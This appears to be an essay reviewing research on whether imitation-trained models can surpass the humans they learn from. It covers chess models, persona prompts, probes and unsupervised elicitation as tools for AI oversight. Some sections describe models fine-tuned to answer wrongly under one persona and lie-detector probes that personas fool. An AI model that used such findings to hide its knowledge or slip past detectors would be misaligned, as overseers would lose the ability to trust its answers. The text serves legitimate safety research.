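Zhang and colleagues checked where the extra chess strength came from. In 100 games against a weak version of Stockfish, they compared the low-temperature moves of the model capped at 1000 with the moves it would have made at normal temperature. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits their view that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that the mistake differs from player to player.

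It may also explain why the model capped at 1500 gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone rated 1000 plays roughly like someone rated 1500 who makes random slips, while a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player with slips. To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Their measure was the entropy of the moves, divided by its highest possible value:

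H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂(number of legal moves).

The measure of how much moves vary is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. As predicted, moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. But this compares only three datasets, and few mid-game positions come up often enough to count. Moves can also vary because a position has several good ones, rather than because players make mistakes.

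Another possible explanation is that these models are too small to play much better than 1500, whatever they learn from. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached roughly the same level, as we'd expect if size was the limit. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a similar model of the same size on games with an average rating of 1690. It scored 64% against a version of Stockfish that he puts at about 1300, which implies a rating of around 1400. A model half the size scored 46% after training on the same games. The rating scales in the two papers aren't strictly comparable, but size clearly matters, and a model can easily end up below the people it learned from.

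The Maia programs give similarly mixed evidence. Each one learned to predict the moves of Lichess players at a single level. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each plays above the level it learned from, and compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. But one undated snapshot of the 1900 version's Lichess profile shows a rating of 1751. This is weak evidence because a program's rating depends partly on whom it plays, but it agrees with Zhang and colleagues that imitating stronger players brings a smaller improvement over them.

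Abreu and colleagues tested the vote without a limit of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs from 100 simulated experts about fictional people and places, which the model could not have read about before. In one version, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the others. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 divided their votes among many false ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

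They don't expect real errors to be this scattered, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. They argue that selection can still work in that case. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics, and mostly wrote about those topics. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right, and it did better the more strictly they kept to their own topics. But each expert's false beliefs were still random, so the experiment doesn't show that specialists can outweigh a misconception that everyone else shares.

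### Asking for a stronger player

Chess also allows a much cleaner test of expert prompts, because experimenters can tell a model exactly how good a player to imitate, or find out what skill level the model has inferred for the player it is imitating.

Karvonen's chess models had no access to players' ratings. He trained a linear probe on their activations to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, compared with 69.3% for a model with random parameters. So the larger model had learned to estimate a player's skill from their moves, presumably because this helped it predict the next move.

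To change this estimate, Karvonen subtracted the model's average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from its average in 2,000 games by strong players. He then added the resulting skill vector while the model played, or subtracted it. The models played 5,000 games in each condition, some from the normal starting position and some after 20 random moves. The table gives their scores against the weakest Stockfish level, in percent. (Stockfish searched under a different limit here, so the scores differ a little from those above.)

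| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

From the normal starting position, steering the larger model toward stronger play improved its results by less than three points, while steering it toward weaker play made it play much worse. Even that gain may be slightly inflated, since Karvonen tried several strengths of the steering vector and reported the best. He suggests that the model was already predicting the moves of players better than itself, which left little to gain.

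The gain was much larger in games that opened with 20 random moves. Good players don't open at random, so a model predicting how such a game continues should predict more bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players. Adding the vector corrected that estimate and so restored ability that the model already had. This is selection, and it resembles what assistant training may do for a base model. It also suggests that an expert prompt should help most when something in the context has made the speaker look incompetent.

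Maia-2, a later model, takes the player's rating as an input. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model represents the board less accurately when it imitates a weak player. They used more than a million positions where it predicts a serious mistake for the weakest players and the best move for stronger ones. Their probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The model represented the threat equally well whether or not its predicted move dealt with it.

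Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a move. In a separate test, they strengthened internal features related to the relevant concept. The table shows how often the model chose the best move in positions they had not used for retraining.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original | Features strengthened | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
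| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Strengthening random features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3%, so the choice of features mattered. The experiment shows that a model imitating a weak player can keep most of what it would need to play well. It can't show that the model knows more than it uses at its strongest setting, because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already got right at its highest rating and used its correct moves there as the training target.

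### Ratings that no player has

The obvious next step is to ask for a player better than anyone in the data. Some chess models would accept such a request. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, for example, describes a model that represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a beginner rated 500 and one for a top professional rated 3000. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives the blend as

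e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

For a rating of 3500, γ is −0.2, so the model would receive 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, uses a similar blend whose strong end represents a rating of 5000, far above any human's.

Searches found no published test of how well such a model plays when its rating label is above the range it learned from. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2500, which lies inside that range. He disabled the model's attention heads one at a time to measure how much each affected the score of a given move. As the rating rose, the heads that affected the score most were in steadily later layers. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of these heads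 in the eight-layer model increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece.

So a higher rating changes how the model computes a move and doesn't just make its final choice less careless. The shift might continue beyond 2500, but that wouldn't show that the moves keep getting better, because Litman measured where the computation takes place, not how well the model plays, and the same shift occurred for outright blunders. The closest thing to a test of an extreme request is Karvonen's remark that adding too much of the skill vector makes his models produce illegal moves and random characters.

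Even real examples of much better play may not help a model that can't work out why the moves are good. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Karvonen's 50-million-parameter chess model on the games of each of ten grandmasters. The games had an average rating of 2817. The copies scored 57.8 to 65.6% against the weakest Stockfish level, compared with 54.1% for the original model. A real grandmaster would win practically every game. Illegal moves, which lost the game at once, explain part of the shortfall, but preventing them added only 11 to 15 points for the five copies tested.

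Frisoni and colleagues then combined five of the copies into one model, with a trained router that picks two of them at each step. The combined model beat every individual copy. It also beat similar combinations whose parts were trained on random mixtures of the same games, so choosing which players' copies to use seems to have helped, as selection predicts. But the combined model surpassed only imitations of grandmasters, not the grandmasters themselves.

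### Asking for a better result

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a label similar to the rating, called the return, which is the total reward that a sequence of actions earns. They label each recorded attempt at a task with its return, train a model to predict the actions from the label, and then ask the model for a high return. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is the best-known example. Zhang and colleagues mention it as another way to transcend the data, because users can ask for a higher return than any recorded attempt earned.

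The theory is less encouraging. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves that the method comes close to the best possible policy if the requested return occurs in the data with some minimum probability from every starting point and actions have nearly predictable results. A return higher than any in the data fails the first condition. Requesting one might still work, depending on how the model generalizes.

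The second condition matters because high returns can come from luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If you ask for 10, the model will gamble every time, since only gamblers ever earned 10. It will earn 1 on average. Asking a model for "the most successful forecaster of all time" could fail in the same way, because it might imitate people who made extreme predictions and happened to be right.

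*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that such failures happen because the result users ask for differs from the one they care about. If the two match, asking for success gives a safe but cautious improvement, because it shifts probability toward actions that succeed more often, just as a quality label shifts it toward better answers.

Suppose people choose equally often between an action that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, so they succeed half the time overall. A model that predicts what successful people did will choose the better action 90% of the time and succeed 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. That is much better than the average person's 50%, but worse than the 90% it would get by always choosing the better action. If the two actions instead succeed 52% and 48% of the time, the model succeeds 50.08% of the time, compared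 with 50% for the people.

A model can beat every recorded attempt if it combines the good first half of one with the good second half of another, which would mean selecting individual steps instead of whole attempts. But *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example where Decision Transformer fails to do this reliably, even though every action has a fixed result and the data include every possible action in every situation. The proof assumes something about how the model handles sequences it hasn't seen, so it doesn't show that the method always fails.

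### Answers that none of the sources had

So far, every gain has come from selecting or averaging what people already did. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* explains why this falls short of the most ambitious standard, which is to beat the person who knows most about a question. A model could have a lower average error than any single person and still not meet that standard on any question. The essay argues that to meet it, a model would have to combine people's knowledge in new ways, start from better assumptions about the world, or use knowledge that people apply but can't state.

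Abreu and colleagues tested the first of these possibilities with questions that required two facts. For example, naming the birthplace of a book's author requires knowing who wrote the book and where that person was born. In the test questions, one expert knew the first fact and a different expert knew the second, so no single expert could answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the experts' facts. To show it what two-step questions look like, they also trained it on up to 80,000 two-step answers that a single expert could have given.

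The model answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which entities often appear together. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem back into selection, because the model then answers two questions in turn, and some expert could have answered each one.

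This is a modest kind of extrapolation. The model knew nearly all the individual facts, but it failed to combine them about two-thirds of the time when it didn't write anything down. The simulated experts in this experiment also never wrote anything false.

The essay gives a more ambitious example of better assumptions. Suppose a model has read many records of where the planets were, and the records contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", the model should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. If the text begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model should predict the observation itself, and could use the pattern to do so. The essay's author knew of no clear case where a language model had done this. If a model can do it, it would need records of what happened as well as people's opinions about it, and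 a prompt that asks for the record, since a prompt describing a wiser astronomer would still ask for an opinion.

### From moves to judgments

Error averaging probably carries over best to judging, as long as the errors are slips. A tired reviewer misses a flaw she would normally catch, and another reviewer misses a different one. A model that learned from both and gives its most probable verdict could be more reliable than either. This is also one reason a panel of model judges can do better than a single one.

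A vote will not remove mistakes that judges share, and these are common even in chess. In each of the positions that Jiao and colleagues studied, Maia-2's most probable move for the weakest players was a serious mistake. If Maia-2 predicts such players well, more of them make that mistake than play any other move, so a vote among them would choose it. Jiao and colleagues selected positions where this was true, so we can't tell how common such positions are. But a vote can leave more than a million blunders in place and still gain hundreds of rating points, because there are many other blunders in a game that it can avoid.

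An overseer may not have that advantage. Judges often share textbooks, training and evidence, and one shared mistake may be enough to lose the diamond.

Conditioning can select for better judges when their subject matter, writing style or a reliable record of their results distinguishes them from worse ones. Subject matter can mislead because, as the essay points out, the same process that makes a model answer questions about insects like an entomologist makes it answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Records of results work better, but for judgments they exist only where someone eventually found out who was right.

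Combining knowledge from different people could help an overseer in a way that the chess example barely illustrates. One engineer may know that a certain coolant damages rubber, and another that a reactor's valve has a rubber seal. Neither would object to a plan to switch to that coolant, but a model that had learned from both might. The results with two-step questions suggest that the model would need to write out its reasoning to have a good chance of noticing the problem.

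None of these experiments capped the skill of human judges as Zhang and colleagues did with chess players. Researchers could do so by having many reviewers look for flaws in reports, including one kind that only the best reviewers notice. They would then leave the best reviewers' verdicts out of the training data and ask the model to answer as a better reviewer than any in that data. If the model identified that kind of flaw, and had not learned about it from some other text, that would be evidence that a model can extrapolate to better judgment than it was trained on.

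## When accuracy rises, is the model simulating a judge or reporting what it knows?

Suppose that telling a model it is a physician raises its score on a medical exam from 80% to 85%. The persona may have led the model to predict what a physician would say. Or the model may already have represented the additional correct answers as true, and the persona only led it to report them.

Exam scores barely distinguish a model that simulates a judge from one that reports what it knows. If physicians as a group are right on 980 of 1,000 questions, a perfect simulator of physicians scores 98% and a model that knows every answer and reports it scores 100%, so the two differ on only 20 questions. If physicians also wrote the answer key, it contains their 20 mistakes, and the two scores are swapped.

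### Two answers to one equation

A persona can only bring out an answer that the model represents but doesn't give. Joshi and colleagues looked for such answers in their arithmetic world, where every made-up operator has a true and a false meaning. They trained two linear probes on the last layer's activations at the equals sign, just before the model answers. One probe was trained to predict the result under the true meaning and the other under the false meaning. They tested both on equations with the fourth operator, which the model had never seen agents D to G use. As controls, they trained probes to predict the result of an unrelated operation.

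| What the probe predicts | D (untruthful) | E (mixed) | F (mixed) | G (truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

Both answers were much easier to recover than the controls, whichever agent was speaking. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then selects one based on the agent's persona. That could also explain why fine-tuning on a few hundred true answers changed Alpaca so much, since it would only have to change which answer the model selects.

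The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. Even the truthful agents use the false meaning up to 20% of the time, so a good predictor must give both answers some probability whoever is speaking. The last layer feeds directly into that prediction, so both answers should show up there. The false answer was hardest to recover for G, who would seldom give it, which fits this explanation. Because the true meanings were random, the probes don't show that the model favored either answer as its own.

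### Alice and Bob

A better test is to take a model that learned the right answers in pre-training and teach it to give wrong ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. They fine-tuned each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

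Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. When checking addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 312 + 425 = 737 and accepts 312 + 425 = 837. In geography, he assumes that a region's largest city is its capital.

The researchers trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The model outputs the correct answer when Alice is in the prompt, so a probe could succeed during training by finding either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output. These can differ when Bob is in the prompt.

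They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Probes that learned Bob's labels set the floor at 0.53, and probes that learned the correct labels set the ceiling at 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, which recovers 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers worked best. Those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the correct ones, as if the model changed the correct answer into Bob's before the output.

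The result is weaker on a set of science questions, where the best method recovered only 40% of the gap. Two methods that find a direction without correct labels recovered 54% when the researchers fitted them to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when they fitted them to all the questions. This drop is concerning because such methods are meant to learn from questions that nobody can label.

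The successful probes could also have found either the truth or "what Alice would say", because Alice answers everything correctly. Mallen and colleagues show that a model can represent a better answer than the one it gives, but they don't show that this answer can be better than a well-informed person's.

### Labels that fit together

If models hold better answers than they give, developers might get at them without describing any judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained base models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that support each other. Write xᵢ for an example, such as a claim that a solution is correct, and yᵢ for its label, true or false. The score of a whole set of labels is

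U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The last term penalizes labels that can't be true together, such as "correct" on two different answers to the same math problem. Without it, the method could get a high score by marking everything true. The constant α sets the balance between the sum and the penalty.

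The search starts with about eight examples and random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), so that it can recover from early mistakes. T shrinks over time, which makes the search less likely to accept a lower U. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels.

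| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The reference labels in the first three rows are the correct answers. In the last row, each label is one person's opinion, and the model's own labels worked better. But the test for that row counts the majority view of four people as correct, so the model's labels made it better at predicting what most people prefer, which a human simulator would also be good at. The model may simply have avoided the noise in individual opinions.

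The blogger task is more interesting because the correct answers don't depend on anyone's judgment; the bloggers reported their own gender. Five annotators guessed it correctly only about 60% of the time, so the model had picked up a pattern they missed. It could have learned this pattern from text in which people mention their gender and also write about their lives, and so from facts rather than opinions. Five recruited readers are a weak comparison, but this is the clearest sign in the study that a model had learned something its human judges had not.

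Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models just tolerate bad labels. They made label sets that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors, and these gave substantially worse results. They also designed a task to be impossible, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

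At a larger scale, they trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model trained on such labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of earlier results, had reported that a similar assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. Another model graded both comparisons, so neither result is much evidence about accuracy beyond human judgment.

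### Coherent and wrong

Labels can be consistent with each other and still be false. If a committed believer in astrology labeled a thousand claims about personality, someone who had read a few hundred of the labels could predict the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which gives the theory behind the method, defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers. It argues that a pre-trained model is the best available guide to coherence because it comes closest to the distribution that generated the data. People wrote most of that data, so a consistent and widely held mistake could also score well.

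Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of failure. They gave a base model math problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Methods that had done well on the plain problems did worse, and the character's agreement lowered performance more than extra punctuation or a change of tense did. In another test, they used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the model was prompted to identify the accurate ones.

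A human simulator tracks what somebody agrees with, so this failure matters most here. Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute in place of Wen and colleagues' search. It repeatedly relabels examples in light of its own earlier labels, and earlier work had found it about as accurate. They also tried combining several predictors, and combining unlabeled hard questions with labeled easy ones. These helped only sometimes.

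### When the student copies the teacher

Ordinary training on human labels runs into the same problem more directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem using small models in place of human labelers. They fine-tuned much larger models from the GPT-4 family on the small models' labels and tested whether the large models outperformed the small ones.

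The student usually outperformed its teacher. On 22 language tasks, it closed more than 20% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached when trained on correct labels, and the largest students often closed more than half. On predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

But the students also learned the teacher's mistakes. Their agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if they share errors. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the teacher's wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, or a third of the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even within the first pass through the data. Burns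 and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on these labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly.

Two findings are more hopeful. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicted the label, raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the largest student. In a few of the best cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its training labels.

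This may not extend to human teachers. A small model's errors may be hard for a large model to predict because they look arbitrary, whereas human errors are common in the large model's pre-training text and so may be much easier to predict. In initial experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students improved less on their teachers when the teacher's errors were easy to imitate, though the extra training term could still help.

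### Asking an expert who was wrong

Researchers can tell a simulator from a direct reporter by asking about something that experts of a particular time or school got wrong. For example, a researcher could give a model the persona of a leading London physician in 1850 and ask what spreads cholera. Most such physicians blamed foul air, so a simulator would give that answer, while a direct reporter would say that a bacterium in contaminated water spreads it.

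A single question is weak evidence, so researchers would need two sets of questions, one that physicians of 1850 got right and one that they got wrong. Suppose the model represents the correct answer to 90% of the questions in each set.

| With the 1850 physician persona | Questions they got right | Questions they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | about 100% | about 0% |
| Direct reporter | 90% | 90% |

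If someone looked only at the first column, the simulator would seem to be the better judge.

A model told to *play* a physician of 1850 is following instructions when it blames disease on foul air. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses stricter prompts that tell the model to assume it never learned anything after a given year, so an error there could also be obedience. For this test, the prompt should ask for the correct answer and mention the physician only as a sign of competence.

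The closest existing experiment is by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen historical personas, including Darwin, and wrote false statements that each person would probably have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They paired these with false statements on similar topics that the same person would have rejected. They used probes to measure how true each model represented each statement to be, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

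The models took on the characters easily. With a prompt alone, Llama identified itself as the historical person every time. But even after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the era's false beliefs moved only 0.05 toward the true end of the scale. When the researchers had the model assert a belief and then told it that many experts disagree, it defended the era's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the era's true beliefs. It often backed down while staying in character.

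So these models could talk like a mistaken expert while still representing the modern answer. They behaved like a human simulator but still had the information needed for direct reporting. The probe readings warrant some caution, because plausible falsehoods already scored well above 0 before the fine-tuning, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

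Deeper training had a larger effect. The researchers also used Open Character Training, which teaches a model a written description of a character's worldview and then trains it on its own reflections in that character. After this training, Llama defended the era's false beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. If the same thing happened with an overseer persona, training it thoroughly could damage knowledge that a light prompt leaves intact.

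### Can a probe see past the persona?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, worked with answers that the models wrote themselves. They gave three models fifteen personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, among them a Ptolemaic astronomer, a phlogiston chemist and a Victorian who blames disease on bad air. The prompts described the persona but didn't tell the model what to believe. On 1,486 questions, all three models gave the false answer in character and the correct one as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions where this happened, so the number doesn't tell us how often a mistaken persona produces a mistaken answer.

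They then placed each model's correct answer and its false one after the same persona prompt and tested whether probes could distinguish them. On Llama 3.3 70B, several could not. One detector follows each answer with the question "Did you lie?" and uses the activations at the reply. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 under the original prompts to 0.328 under the shared prompt, so it tended to score the false answer as more honest.

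Part of this happens because the probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In a separate test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One candidate answer was correct but in round brackets, and the other was wrong but in square brackets. Nearly every earlier probe favored the wrong one. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included orders to answer falsely, and it reached 0.976 on the persona questions. Because following instructions and telling the truth no longer always went together in the training data, the probe had to be fitted to distinguish them.

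This casts some doubt on Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, which was trained on similar plain statements. A probe of that general kind scored only 0.607 here on the same model. The two results may not conflict, though, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe stopped working in chat prompts at some middle layers and used a later layer where it still worked. Their challenge test, which doesn't use a probe, also supports the same conclusion as their probe results.

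The new probe has the same limitation as the Alice probe. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, and they dropped every question that the assistant got wrong. The probe recovers the assistant's opinion while the model is speaking as the astronomer. If that opinion is itself a prediction of what informed people today believe, the probe has found a second simulated judge.

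### What each result would mean for an overseer

The full test would be to find a persona that raises accuracy and then try the same persona on the experts' mistakes. The possible results have quite different consequences, but none of these experiments included both steps.

If the persona repeats the experts' errors, its accuracy depends on how the model represents the expert. An idealized overseer has no recorded errors to repeat, so the model would probably simulate her with the errors of the people she most resembles. In that case, a fake diamond that fooled all of them would fool her too.

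If the model outputs what the expert believed but represents the correct answer internally, the persona masks information the model contains. Developers should then drop the persona and try to extract the answer with probes or consistent labels. They would still have to show that those methods keep working on questions whose answers nobody can check.

If an expert persona improves a model's answers on questions the experts got right and doesn't worsen them on questions the experts got wrong, the model isn't simulating those experts. But it could still be simulating people who came later rather than reporting the truth. For example, today's models have read many explanations of how cholera spreads, so a model that is asked to answer as a physician from 1850 and corrects that physician's mistakes may be simulating a physician from 2026.

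A stricter test would use a model whose training data does not contain the answer. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) finds that current models are unconvincing when prompted to write as people of the past, and notes that later knowledge leaks into fine-tuned models. It discusses GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Most geologists of that time thought the continents stayed where they were, even though they knew of matching fossils on opposite sides of oceans. Researchers could ask such a model whether the continents had moved, and prompt it to answer as a geologist wiser than any of that time.

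The researchers would have to remove from the training data the work of the few writers who already believed that continents move, such as Alfred Wegener. Otherwise, the model could succeed by selecting their view instead of extrapolating. GPT-1914 is in the same class as GPT-2 and probably too weak for the task, so its failure would mean little. If a stronger model of this kind consistently answered many such questions correctly, that would be evidence of extrapolation. The researchers would also have to ask each question without the persona, because the model might have worked out the answer from the fossils alone.
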